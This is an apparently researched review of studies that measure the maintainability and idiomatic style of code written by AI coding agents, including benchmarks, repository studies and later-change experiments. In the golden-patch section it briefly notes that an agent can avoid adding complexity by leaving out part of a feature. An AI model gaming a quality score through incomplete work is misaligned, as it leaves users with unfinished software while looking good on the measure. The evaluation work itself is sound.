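Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are flagged as wasteful, cloned, or both. The researchers wrote 137 rules to flag wasteful patterns, based on code they had observed, best practice and common complaints on social media. A line that breaks several rules counts once. If a 200-line program has 30 flagged lines and 24 cloned lines, and 6 lines are both, its verbosity is 48 ÷ 200 = 0.24.

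### What happened as agents extended their code

The researchers gave 15 models a prompt with little instruction beyond satisfying the specification. GPT-5.5 did best, strictly solving 14.8% of checkpoints, and no agent solved every checkpoint of any problem.

Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (one agent's attempts at the successive checkpoints of one problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a CC of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. In the forge problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. The agent first used Python's standard library for reading command-line options, then replaced it with a hand-written loop that handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches. It never moved the repeated logic into a helper function.

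Copying also explains most of the growth in verbosity. Structural duplication rose by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of lines that broke the rules rose by only 0.3%.

The researchers computed both scores for 473 open-source Python repositories to see whether human-written code changes in the same way. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each repository's history.

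| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Agent code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as human code. The human figures hardly depend on a project's popularity. Average erosion was 0.33 for hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 for projects with at least 10,000, so the gap does not come from comparing agents with only the most popular projects.

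The comparison of growth rates is weaker because the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a repository's step is the interval between two sampled commits. Some repositories have two million lines, so the same amount of new code would barely change a percentage. Verbosity also rose in 68% of human histories, so human code commonly becomes bloated over time too.

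No person wrote the 36 benchmark programs, so the averages may reflect the kind of program as well as its author. Some respected human-written projects also score badly. Scikit-learn, whose maintainers METR had recruited, has a verbosity of only 0.094 but an erosion of 0.407. Transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because of its deliberate repetition.

Even within the benchmark, a plain line count predicts the cost of the next checkpoint better than erosion does (correlations of 0.50 and 0.17). Erosion also barely correlates with whether the next checkpoint's tests pass.

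### Asking agents for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether instructions could prevent the decline. In an "anti-slop" prompt, they told the agent to avoid patterns such as oversized functions, trivial wrappers, heavy nesting and variables used only once. In a "plan-first" prompt, they told it to plan before writing any code and to refactor at the end.

According to the paper's abstract, quality guidance lowers initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third, which is about right for verbosity but much too low for erosion. The summary of results in the body gives maximum reductions of 34.8% for verbosity and 62.3% for erosion, and the averages for each model support the body's figures. With the anti-slop prompt, erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex (34%), from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4 (45%) and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5 (57%). Verbosity fell by between 27%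 and 36%.

The prompts mostly improved the initial code. Quality still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, although GPT-5.4's code improved over the course of a problem under the anti-slop prompt. Cost per checkpoint rose by 12.1% on average, and correctness usually fell. GPT-5.5 strictly solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the plain prompt and 18 with the anti-slop prompt. The strict score exaggerates the loss because failures carry over to later checkpoints. Without the tests from earlier checkpoints, the share solved fell only from 28.1% to 24.0%.

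Kadam found no such benefit when models had a single attempt at shorter tasks. General instructions to write good code increased the number of maintainability warnings for every model and left complexity almost unchanged. The anti-slop prompt is more specific and names several of the patterns that the verbosity rules penalise, so some of its effect may come from telling models what the score penalises.

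### Scores for newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for models released since the paper. Snorkel AI helped fund the research. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons.

| Model and effort | Strictly solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.701 | 0.229 | $1.33 |
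| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.559 | 0.158 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.700 | 0.347 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.495 | 0.240 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.467 | 0.240 | $7.91 |

Newer models write less redundant code. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scores below the human average of 0.19 for verbosity. Erosion has improved little since GPT-5.5 and remains well above the human average of 0.34. Erosion also depends heavily on effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.700 at medium effort and 0.495 at extra high, a wider gap than between most pairs of models. When two models are run at different effort settings, the difference in their erosion scores may come mainly from the settings.

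The leaderboard also needs careful reading because it lists the older GPT-5.4 three times under the same label. The three entries' scores match the paper's results for the three prompts, and the leaderboard's lowest erosion score, 0.280, comes from the anti-slop run.

The verbosity scores have also changed. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page, a snapshot from June, lists GPT-5.5's verbosity as 0.269, but it is now 0.319. Its erosion is still 0.494, so the code is probably the same and the rules have probably changed. Finally, the column for lines flagged by rules lists 0.826 for GPT-6 Astra at extra high effort. This can't be a share of all lines, which is how the page defines it, because verbosity includes every flagged line and is only 0.158.

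### Evidence from real projects

Benchmark programs have no users or reviewers. To see what happens in real projects, He and colleagues studied 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the repository's first Cursor configuration file and compared these repositories with 1,380 others that had not adopted Cursor but used the same languages and had similar recent activity.

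The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the projects that adopted Cursor with the change in the others over the same months. If warnings grew by 50% in the adopters and by 15% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be an increase of about 30% (1.50 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.30). The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed alike without Cursor. This can't be proven, but the two groups did follow similar trends before adoption.

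Cursor increased static analysis warnings by 30.3% and total cognitive complexity by 41.6%, and both increases persisted. The paper's discussion also gives 25.1% for complexity, which does not match its table of estimates. The number of lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Duplication rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

In a second model with stronger controls for growth in the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. Code size therefore again explains most of the increase in warnings in adopting projects, but only part of the increase in complexity. Some projects in both groups used other AI tools, so the estimates do not measure the effect of using AI compared with using none. They also reflect the AI models of 2024 and 2025.

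In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits whose metadata named an AI assistant as author or co-author, drawn from 6,299 repositories. They ran linters and a security scanner on each changed file before and after the commit, and attributed a problem to the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. Of the 484,366 problems they found this way, 89.3% were code smells, meaning patterns that make code harder to maintain.

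Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Those commits must have introduced between 11 and 21 problems each on average. In one case, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant. Reviewers like this kind of change, but Copilot never defined the constant, so the code crashed. A maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later.

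Of the problems that the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. It is hard to say whether that is high, because they did not measure the same rate for human commits. Developers did not necessarily fix the other 77.3%, since a problem also disappears when someone deletes the code around it.

### How the choice of human code changes the verdict

In some comparisons, human code looks worse than AI-generated code. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) ran SonarQube on human and GPT-4o answers to Python programming problems. The human answers came from sites such as Codeforces, which hosts programming contests. GPT-4o wrote its answers in three ways: from the question alone, with sample solutions in the prompt, and after further training on similar problems.

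Of all the bugs SonarQube found in the four sets of answers, the human-written set contained 89% at the introductory level and 95% at the competition level. On introductory problems, GPT-4o working from the question alone had 3.6 times the human odds of producing a code smell. The difference was not significant on harder problems.

A SonarQube "bug" is a code pattern associated with failures, not an observed failure. When 15 answers from each set were run, all 15 human answers worked, compared with 13 from GPT-4o with sample solutions, 8 with the question alone and 7 after further training. The further-trained model had the fewest warnings overall and the lowest pass rate. Fifteen answers per set is a small sample, but it is enough to show that SonarQube's bug count cannot replace running the code.

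The human answers were also an easy standard to beat. Contestants write a program to pass once and then abandon it, whereas SonarQube's default rules are meant for code that a team will maintain. For example, SonarQube rated an unused import in one human answer as critical, although it had no effect on the result. Orlanski and colleagues instead compared agents' new programs with repositories that people had maintained for years. The same AI-generated code could therefore look better than the contest answers but worse than the maintained projects.

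Results on duplication vary for similar reasons. In SlopCodeBench, agents copied more and more of their own code. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found more duplication in human-written files than in AI-generated ones. In the human-written files, 27.6% of lines were duplicates, nearly all copied between files. AI-generated files had slightly more copied blocks per file, though (0.504 against 0.448). So evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same code depending on whether they search for copies within each file or across the whole repository.

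Benchmarks built from real pull requests allow a fairer comparison because each task comes with a golden patch. An evaluator can run the same analyser before and after applying each patch, and compare the warnings and complexity added by the agent's patch with those added by the golden patch. The task, the project and its conventions are the same for both. Only patches that pass the tests should count, since an agent can avoid adding complexity by leaving out part of the feature.

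Vendors' figures rarely come with a comparison of this kind. The trade publication LeadDev reports that GitClear and GitKraken, which sell tools to software teams, analyzed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. They found that code reuse fell and refactoring of old code dropped by 74%. Kadam classifies GitClear's earlier reports, along with research by SonarQube's maker Sonar, as grey literature and does not count them as evidence for or against any technique. GitClear and Sonar both benefit commercially if customers worry about code quality.

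The GitClear trend may be real, but it has no comparison group, and much besides AI changed in software development over those years. It also matters whether the 74% refers to the amount of refactoring or to its share of all changes, the measure GitClear's earlier reports tracked. If 20 of every 100 changed lines were refactoring and developers then wrote three times as much other code, the share would fall from 20% to under 8%, even though they refactored as much as before.

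## Measuring whether code is idiomatic

Code can score well on complexity and duplication and still look odd to an experienced reader. Here are four ways for a library's software to list how late each loan is, leaving out loans within the three-day grace period. The loans are in a DataFrame, the table type in the Python data package pandas.

```python
# A: loop
late = []
for days in loans["days_late"]:
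    if days > 3:
        late.append(days)

# B: list comprehension
late = [days for days in loans["days_late"] if days > 3]

# C: pandas selection
late = loans.loc[loans["days_late"] > 3, "days_late"].tolist()

# D: the project's own helper
late = overdue_days(loans)
```

All four versions produce the same list. Which one is idiomatic depends on whether the standard is the language, the library or the project. Guides to Python recommend B, which builds the list in a single expression. Experienced pandas users would write C, because pandas can compare a whole column at once. If the rest of the project calls `overdue_days`, its maintainers will want D so they can change the grace period in one place. An evaluator has to choose one of these standards before choosing a measure.

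### Counting idioms and missed chances

The most direct measure counts how often code uses an idiom and how often it misses a chance to. Zhang, Xing and colleagues built a tool that finds code that could use one of nine Python idioms and rewrites it, described in *Making Python Code Idiomatic by Automatic Refactoring Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (2022). They chose the idioms by comparing the grammars of Python and Java and keeping constructs that only Python has. They ran the tool on 7,638 popular GitHub projects.

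| Idiom | Code that the tool flags | Chances missed |
|---|---|---|
| List comprehension | an empty list, then a loop that only fills it | 7.0% |
| Set comprehension | the same with a set | 14.6% |
| Dictionary comprehension | the same with a dictionary | 20.2% |
| Chained comparison, `a < b < c` | comparisons joined by `and` that share an operand | 66.7% |
| Truth-value test, `if not items` | a condition that compares a value with an empty or zero constant | 16.2% |
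| `else` on a loop | a flag that records whether the loop stopped early, with a test of it afterwards | 22.8% |
| Multiple assignment, `a, b = 2, 3` | consecutive assignments that don't depend on each other, or a swap through a temporary variable | 96.5% |
| Star in a function call, `f(*values)` | arguments that index one sequence at evenly spaced positions | 16.2% |
| Unpacking in a `for` loop | a loop body that picks out parts of each item by fixed index | 6.3% |

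Version A matches the first rule, so it has one missed chance to use an idiom. Version B uses one idiom. Versions C and D have neither, so we can't use the count to rank them, although a pandas user or a maintainer would prefer one of them to B.

The overall rate also depends heavily on which idioms are on the list. The projects used an idiom in 44% of the places where they could have, but the rate rises to 84% without multiple assignment, which accounts for 86% of the missed opportunities. Popular projects write `a = 2` and `b = 3` on separate lines 96.5% of the time, so experienced Python programmers probably don't regard the combined form as the normal one. Comparing grammars identifies constructs that are peculiar to Python, but Python programmers don't always prefer them.

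The tool is accurate about the code it flags. Detection was correct in 99.5% of the 3,215 rewrites that Zhang and colleagues checked by running the projects' tests, and in 99.8% of another 900 they checked by hand. In one error, the tool proposed changing `if xpath_results == []` to `if not xpath_results`. The two conditions differ when the variable holds an empty string, so the change would have introduced a bug.

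Those figures don't show how many chances to use an idiom the tool misses. A follow-up paper, *Refactoring to Pythonic Idioms* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2024), describes a loop that the rules skipped because it contained two `continue` statements, which a set comprehension cannot include. A programmer can negate the two conditions, join them with `and`, and write the comprehension. The paper's own method combines rules with a language model. Its precision (the share of flagged code that is a real chance to use the idiom) and recall (the share of real chances that it flags) are both close to or above 90% for every idiom.

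### Lint rules and the example of Rust

Linters apply similar rules to a wider range of patterns, but their coverage varies. In 2022, Pylint had rules for only two of the nine idioms, chained comparisons and truth-value tests, so it did not flag the loop in version A.

Researchers have used lint rules most heavily to study translation from C to Rust. The Rust compiler checks that a program uses memory safely, but it can't check some operations allowed inside an `unsafe` block, such as reading through a raw pointer, a memory address that may not be valid. C programs use pointers a lot, and if a translator copies them into `unsafe` blocks, its output can pass every test and still be essentially C in Rust syntax.

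*C2SaferRust* (2025) counts raw pointers and the lines, type casts and function calls inside unsafe code. *SACTOR* (2025) divides the number of tokens in unsafe code by the total number of tokens. Neither measure is enough to identify idiomatic code, because safe code can also follow C habits:

```rust
for i in 0..fees.len() {
    total += fees[i];
}
```

This loop contains no unsafe code, but a Rust programmer would loop over the fees directly or call `fees.iter().sum()`. Clippy, Rust's official linter, flags the index. Researchers therefore usually report Clippy warnings alongside counts of unsafe code.

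The most recent such study, *Beyond Source Code* (Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5.2 translate 300 small C programs in three ways: from the C code, from a written description of what the program does, and from both. GPT-5.2 also wrote the descriptions, and revised a description up to three times if the C program regenerated from it failed the tests.

| Input to the model | Programs that passed, of 300 | Unsafe blocks | Clippy style warnings |
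|---|---|---|---|
| C code only | 296 | 82 | 1,084 |
| Code and description | 295 | 22 | 842 |
| Description only | 286 | 14 | 456 |

The tests and the idiom measures rank the methods in opposite orders. When the model saw the C code, it got slightly more programs right but kept more C idioms. Adding the description barely reduced correctness and removed about three-quarters of the unsafe blocks. The programs came from programming contests, and newer models may behave differently.

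Warning counts have to take program size into account. If we divide by the lines of Rust, a translator can improve its score by padding the program. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) corrects for this by multiplying the warning rate by the growth in code size. With $W$ warnings, $L_R$ lines of Rust and $L_C$ lines of C, this gives

$$\frac{1000\,W}{L_R} \times \frac{L_R}{L_C} = \frac{1000\,W}{L_C},$$

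which is simply warnings per thousand lines of the original C. Tadesse and colleagues also divide by the C lines. By that measure, translating from the code alone produced 2.4 times as many style warnings as translating from the description alone. Per line of Rust, the ratio would have been only 2.1, because the code-only translations were longer.

A low count of Clippy warnings can also be misleading, because programmers can silence a rule with an `allow` attribute. This is sometimes the right choice. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of translators for a US defence research programme. In one translation, Clippy flagged a hand-written value of pi, but the program needed exactly that value to match the C version's output. Other translations silenced rules for a whole project, which hid real problems. C2Rust,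 a tool that translates C mechanically, suppresses Clippy warnings by default, so some of the least idiomatic Rust could get a perfect score.

Unsafe code is also sometimes necessary. A Rust library that replaces a C library needs `unsafe` to offer C programs the same interface. The sensible design is a thin unsafe wrapper around safe code, but Okhravi and colleagues found a translation in which the unsafe wrapper repeated all of the safe function's logic instead of calling it. Counting unsafe operations doesn't show whether they were needed, so the team also has people review the code. They cite a 2019 study in which the number of lint warnings correlated only weakly with human style grades.

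### Statistical naturalness

Someone has to write lint rules. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) proposed that code, like everyday language, is repetitive enough for a statistical model to predict. An evaluator can train such a model on a reference corpus and measure how improbable new code is under the model.

The simplest version is an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the $n-1$ tokens before it. For code with $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the cross-entropy is

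$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_{i-n+1}, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

A token the model gives a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit to the sum, and one with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits. Lower cross-entropy means the code is more like the corpus.

What counts as idiomatic therefore depends on the training corpus. Version D has six tokens: `late`, `=`, `overdue_days`, `(`, `loans` and `)`. Suppose five of them take 2 bits each. `overdue_days` is very rare in public Python code, so a model trained on that code might need 16 bits for the name, which brings the average to 26 ÷ 6 = 4.3 bits. If the project's own code uses the name often, a model trained on it might need only 3 bits, for an average of 2.2. If version B averages 3 bits under both models, B is rated more idiomatic under the public model and D under the project's model. *On the “naturalness” of buggy code* (2016), a blog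 post on research in this area, describes a compromise that adds a cache of nearby code to a general model. The more often the preceding tokens occur in the cache, the more weight the local probabilities get.

Naturalness and idiom counts can also disagree about what is standard in a language. We can estimate the surprise of each construct from its frequency in the 7,638 projects, treating each choice as a single event. A list comprehension carries 0.1 bits of surprise and the equivalent loop 3.8, so both measures favor the comprehension. But separate assignments carry 0.05 bits and a combined assignment 4.8. An idiom counter would record the separate lines as a missed chance to use an idiom, while a naturalness model would rate them as highly predictable.

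Predictable code can still be bad. If someone pastes the same clumsy block into a file twenty times, a model with a cache will predict the later copies more easily. Good code can also look unfamiliar, since a new algorithm may need unusual operations. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* compared human-written and AI-generated functions, in part by training a separate n-gram model on each author's code. Code from the AI models clustered together, apart from human code. The AI models in the study, which were from the GPT-3.5 generation or only somewhat newer, therefore differed from people in style, but the result doesn't show whose style is better.

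### Similarity to a reference solution

If a task comes with a golden patch, an evaluator can compare the agent's code with that single solution. CodeBLEU, which the survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) lists as a common metric, averages four comparisons: shared token sequences, the same sequences with extra weight on the language's keywords, shared parts of the syntax tree, and shared data flow (which values feed into which variables).

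Jaccard similarity is a related measure that is simpler and easier to check by hand. It is the number of distinct words that two pieces of code share, divided by the number that appear in either. *code_transformed* (2025) uses it as one of its measures of how closely AI-written code resembles human code. Version A contains nine distinct words, counting names, keywords and numbers: `late`, `for`, `days`, `in`, `loans`, `days_late`, `if`, `3` and `append`. Version D contains three, two of which are also in A, so their similarity is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20.

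So if the golden patch used the loop, an agent that called the project's helper would score 0.20. A loop that tested `days < 3` by mistake would score 1.00, because it has the same words as the golden patch. CodeBLEU would penalize the changed operator, but nearly everything else in the faulty loop would still match. A valid solution with a different structure would match very little. Using several reference solutions would reduce the problem, but an open-ended task has more good solutions than anyone can collect.

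### Conformity with the repository

A golden patch shows one choice the project's developers made, and the rest of the repository shows many more. A simple measure of conformity is the share of comparable places in the repository where developers made the same choice as the agent. If the project's code extracts late loans in 20 places and uses `overdue_days` in 18 of them, version D scores 0.9.

But many projects have no consistent practice to match. In the study of nine idioms, 3,814 projects had a loop that could have been a list comprehension, and 3,619 of them also had list comprehensions elsewhere. A project's most common practice can also be out of date. Suppose the team has decided to replace `overdue_days` with a new function and has so far converted two of the 20 places. An agent that uses the new function scores 0.1, even though it does what the maintainers want.

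Written guidelines can settle such cases, and a model judge can apply them. The evaluator gives the judge the patch and a specific criterion, such as "uses the project's existing helper to find late loans". This criterion is much narrower than whether the code is idiomatic. The table shows the result for each of the four versions, assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

| Version | Idiom count | Similarity if A is the golden patch | Similarity if D is the golden patch | Uses the helper |
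|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: loop | 1 missed | 1.00 | 0.20 | no |
| B: comprehension | 1 used | 0.89 | 0.22 | no |
| C: pandas | none | 0.36 | 0.29 | no |
| D: helper | none | 0.20 | 1.00 | yes |

B does best on idioms, only D meets the criterion, and similarity is highest for whichever version the golden patch happened to use. None of these measures rates C highest, although a pandas expert might. A judge could recognise C as good pandas code if the criterion covered that.

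Judges make mistakes even on narrow questions. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to find code that could use a chained comparison, it often suggested single comparisons such as `start is not None`, which have nothing to chain. A rule requiring two comparisons would have prevented this. Models have improved since that 2024 study, but it still makes sense to use a rule for anything a rule can decide.

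### Two ways to print a warning

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a specific criterion mattered. The benchmark, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects. In one task, the agent must add a C++ helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints the prefix `warning:` and returns an output stream, and then use it for every warning in the project. The stream is currently standard error, the channel programs use for error messages and warnings.

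Some of the warnings run over several lines. The maintainers wanted the whole message to go through the helper, as in this shortened example:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Most schemas need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line only:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Most schemas need them.\n";
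```

Both versions print the same text, because `std::cerr` is standard error. But the second assumes that the helper writes to standard error. If a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first version will keep working. The second will send part of the message to the file and the rest to the terminal, and the maintainer will have to find and correct every such call.

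Most of the other measures would miss this. A test that reads the output can't distinguish the versions, and their words are almost identical. The existing code doesn't show how to use the helper, because the helper is new. A lint rule could ban `std::cerr` outside the helper, but it would also flag ordinary error messages that should go to `std::cerr`. The criterion catches the problem because somebody who knew the code anticipated it. It would not catch an unrelated lapse that nobody had thought of.

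The benchmark treats this criterion as a blocker, so a patch that fails it scores zero. That is strict, since the task description doesn't mention multi-line messages and a reviewer might just ask for a small correction. But the description does ask for a helper that handles all warnings, and the second version undermines that purpose.

### Whether idiomatic code is easier to read

The preferred `LOG_WARNING()` version has a clear advantage for maintenance. For many other idioms, people assume an advantage that researchers have rarely tested.

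da Costa and da Costa (2026), in *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, tracked the eye movements of 32 undergraduates as they worked out what short Python programs would print. With list comprehensions, the students took 55% longer than with equivalent `for` loops (p = 0.01), and their eyes kept returning to the line with the comprehension. They also took 60% longer with `while` loops, which are the less idiomatic choice for going through a list, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

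The clearest result counts against comprehensions, at least for beginners. Some students said comprehensions become more readable once you know the syntax, and experienced programmers might not be slower with them. The programs had only four to eight lines, and the comparison with comprehensions used just two tasks. The students also only had to predict the output, not change the code.

Maintainers are divided too. Zhang and colleagues sent 90 of their tool's rewrites to real projects as pull requests. Of the 57 that got a reply, maintainers accepted 34 and rejected 23, and 13 of the rejections were about readability. One developer found an explicit comparison with an empty dictionary clearer than a truth-value test. Acceptance varied a lot by idiom. Maintainers accepted all five dictionary comprehensions that got a reply, but only one of seven rewrites with a star in a function call. A score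 that counts every idiom equally doesn't reflect this difference.

Speed is an equally uncertain justification. In small examples, the nine idioms ran between 1.09 and 2.07 times as fast as the code they replaced. But *Faster or Slower?* (2023) tested the same idioms on a large scale and found that results from synthetic code do not reliably carry over to real projects.

The reduction in unsafe Rust code has a direct benefit because the compiler can check more of the program. The evidence on maintenance is weaker. The translations that used a description had higher Maintainability Index scores than those from C code alone, but that index largely reflects program length, and Tadesse and colleagues did not have developers modify the code.

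## Measuring maintainability by making a later change

The most direct way to find out whether code is easy to change is to have someone change it. An evaluator takes two versions of a program that behave alike and gives the same developer or agent the same next task on each. One version is more maintainable than the other to the extent that the change succeeds more often on it or takes less effort.

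Suppose the library wants `late_fee` to charge a different daily rate for DVDs. An agent tries the change 50 times on each version and gets it right 45 times with the named constants and 38 times with the loop. The loop's success rate is 14 percentage points lower, and the evaluator can use that difference to compare maintainability without deciding in advance whether nesting, length or naming matters.

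### Setting up the comparison

Most studies use many tasks and try each one once per version. Suppose there are $N$ tasks, of which $b$ succeed only on the human-written version and $c$ only on the agent-written one. The cost of the agent's code is

$$\frac{b-c}{N}.$$

With 100 tasks, $b = 14$ and $c = 8$, the drop is 6 percentage points. Tasks with the same result on both versions cancel out. Agents' results vary from run to run, so $b$ and $c$ would both be above zero even if the two versions were identical, but they would be equal on average.

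A person, an agent, or a person using AI can write the first version. Human-written versions usually come from the project's history. This gives them an advantage unrelated to their quality, because developers wrote the project's later code and tests to fit them.

The result also depends on who makes the later change. A strong agent may easily handle code that would delay a person by an afternoon, and a weak agent may fail on both versions. In either case, the measured difference in effort between the versions will be close to zero.

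The evaluator also has to decide whether both versions must pass the same tests before the next task begins. If they don't have to, the effort measured for the next task includes dealing with bugs left over from the first. Requiring it limits the comparison to tasks that the agent handled well, which are probably the easier ones.

Finally, problems may build up over several changes, which is a reason to use long chains of tasks. But as the chain grows, the agent's code and the project's real code differ more, and a task that made sense for the real code may no longer suit the agent's.

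### CodeThread: extending restored functions

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) turn ordinary benchmark tasks into two-step tasks with a method called CodeThread. They delete the bodies of the functions that a task concerns, leaving only the names and parameters. An agent writes new bodies from a description of what each function should do. The same agent then works on the benchmark's issue twice, once starting from the project's original human code and once from the agent-written version. The researchers check each attempt with the benchmark's usual tests.

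Before the second step, the agent's version must pass all the existing tests, which shows that it restored the old behaviour as far as those tests can detect. It must also fail every new test for the coming issue, because otherwise the agent would already have solved some or all of the second task.

Patel and colleagues started from 1,377 tasks in four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. They write that a large majority of tasks passed this filter, but their detailed results include only 754 tasks for MiniMax M2.5 and 704 for GLM 4.7, each roughly half of the original set. All four models had results for 406 tasks. The table shows how many points the resolve rate on those tasks changed when the agent built on agent code instead of human code.

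| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The resolve rate fell in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 points. The exceptions are weak evidence. Claude's gain on FeatBench and GPT-5's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual each come from a single task, and GPT-5's gain on SWE-Bench Pro comes from two. GPT-5's large drop on FeatBench also comes from two tasks. The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring.

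Across all the tasks, including those without results for every model, 454 of about 2,560 pairs had different outcomes. The human code did better in 292 of these (64.3%) and worse in 162, an average gap of 5.1 points. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely by chance, even allowing for the same tasks recurring across models. The gap ranged from 1.0 point for GPT-5 to 8.8 for GLM 4.7.

### What predicted failure on the agent's code

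Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 discordant pairs with complete data to estimate how each of twelve features changes the odds that the human version was the one that succeeded. An odds ratio of 1 means that a feature makes no difference.

None of the four static measures comparing the agent's first version with the human one predicted the outcome. The odds ratios were 0.92 for cyclomatic complexity, 1.00 for cognitive complexity, 1.03 for Halstead volume and 0.92 for lines of code. A change by the agent to how a function checks its inputs or handles errors did predict the outcome, with an odds ratio of 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). If the human version wins 60% of discordant pairs without such a change, it would win about 73% with one.

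Here is an example of the kind of change involved.

```python
fee = loan.daily_fee                      # original
fee = getattr(loan, "daily_fee", None)    # agent's version
```

If a loan has no daily fee, the original stops with an error, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. Both pass if every loan in the existing tests has a fee. But if the next task is to catch the error and report the faulty loan, the obvious error handler will work with the original and fail with the agent's version, which never raises the error.

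A model judge, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, labelled these changes. An auditor checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48 on whether the change concerned input checks or error handling. A second judge's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

The human version was also more likely to win on easier tasks and when the agent's later patch was larger on the agent-written version. Patch size describes the later change rather than the code the agent started from, so it is a symptom and not a cause. All twelve features together explained little, with a McFadden R² of 0.069, where 0 means no improvement over a model without them and 1 means a perfect fit.

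The judge also examined 262 cases in which only the human version succeeded and the agent's first version differed in more than style. The difference remained in the final code in 86% of these cases, but the judge traced the failing test back to it in only 54 of the 262 (20.6%), which leaves most of the failures unexplained.

### SWE-Maintain: agents working from their own history

CodeThread's agents only rewrote function bodies. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make real changes in sequence and build on the results. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode has three tasks from a project's history. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code that contains the developers' earlier patches and once from code that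 contains its own.

Each task has hidden tests. The researchers replayed the developers' patches and kept an episode only if all earlier tests still passed, apart from a few that a later patch deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails when an agent builds on its own code, the agent's changes caused the failure.

The study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of later tasks. The agents' success rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own history, and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. When the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points.

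Both runs start the first task in each episode from identical code, so the difference on that task shows how much of this could be chance. It was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. The gap on the new task also grew, from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third.

The researchers then split the pairs by whether the agent's own code passed the earlier tests before the new task began.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, developers' history | All tests pass, own history | Difference (95% interval) | Difference on the new task alone |
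|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) |

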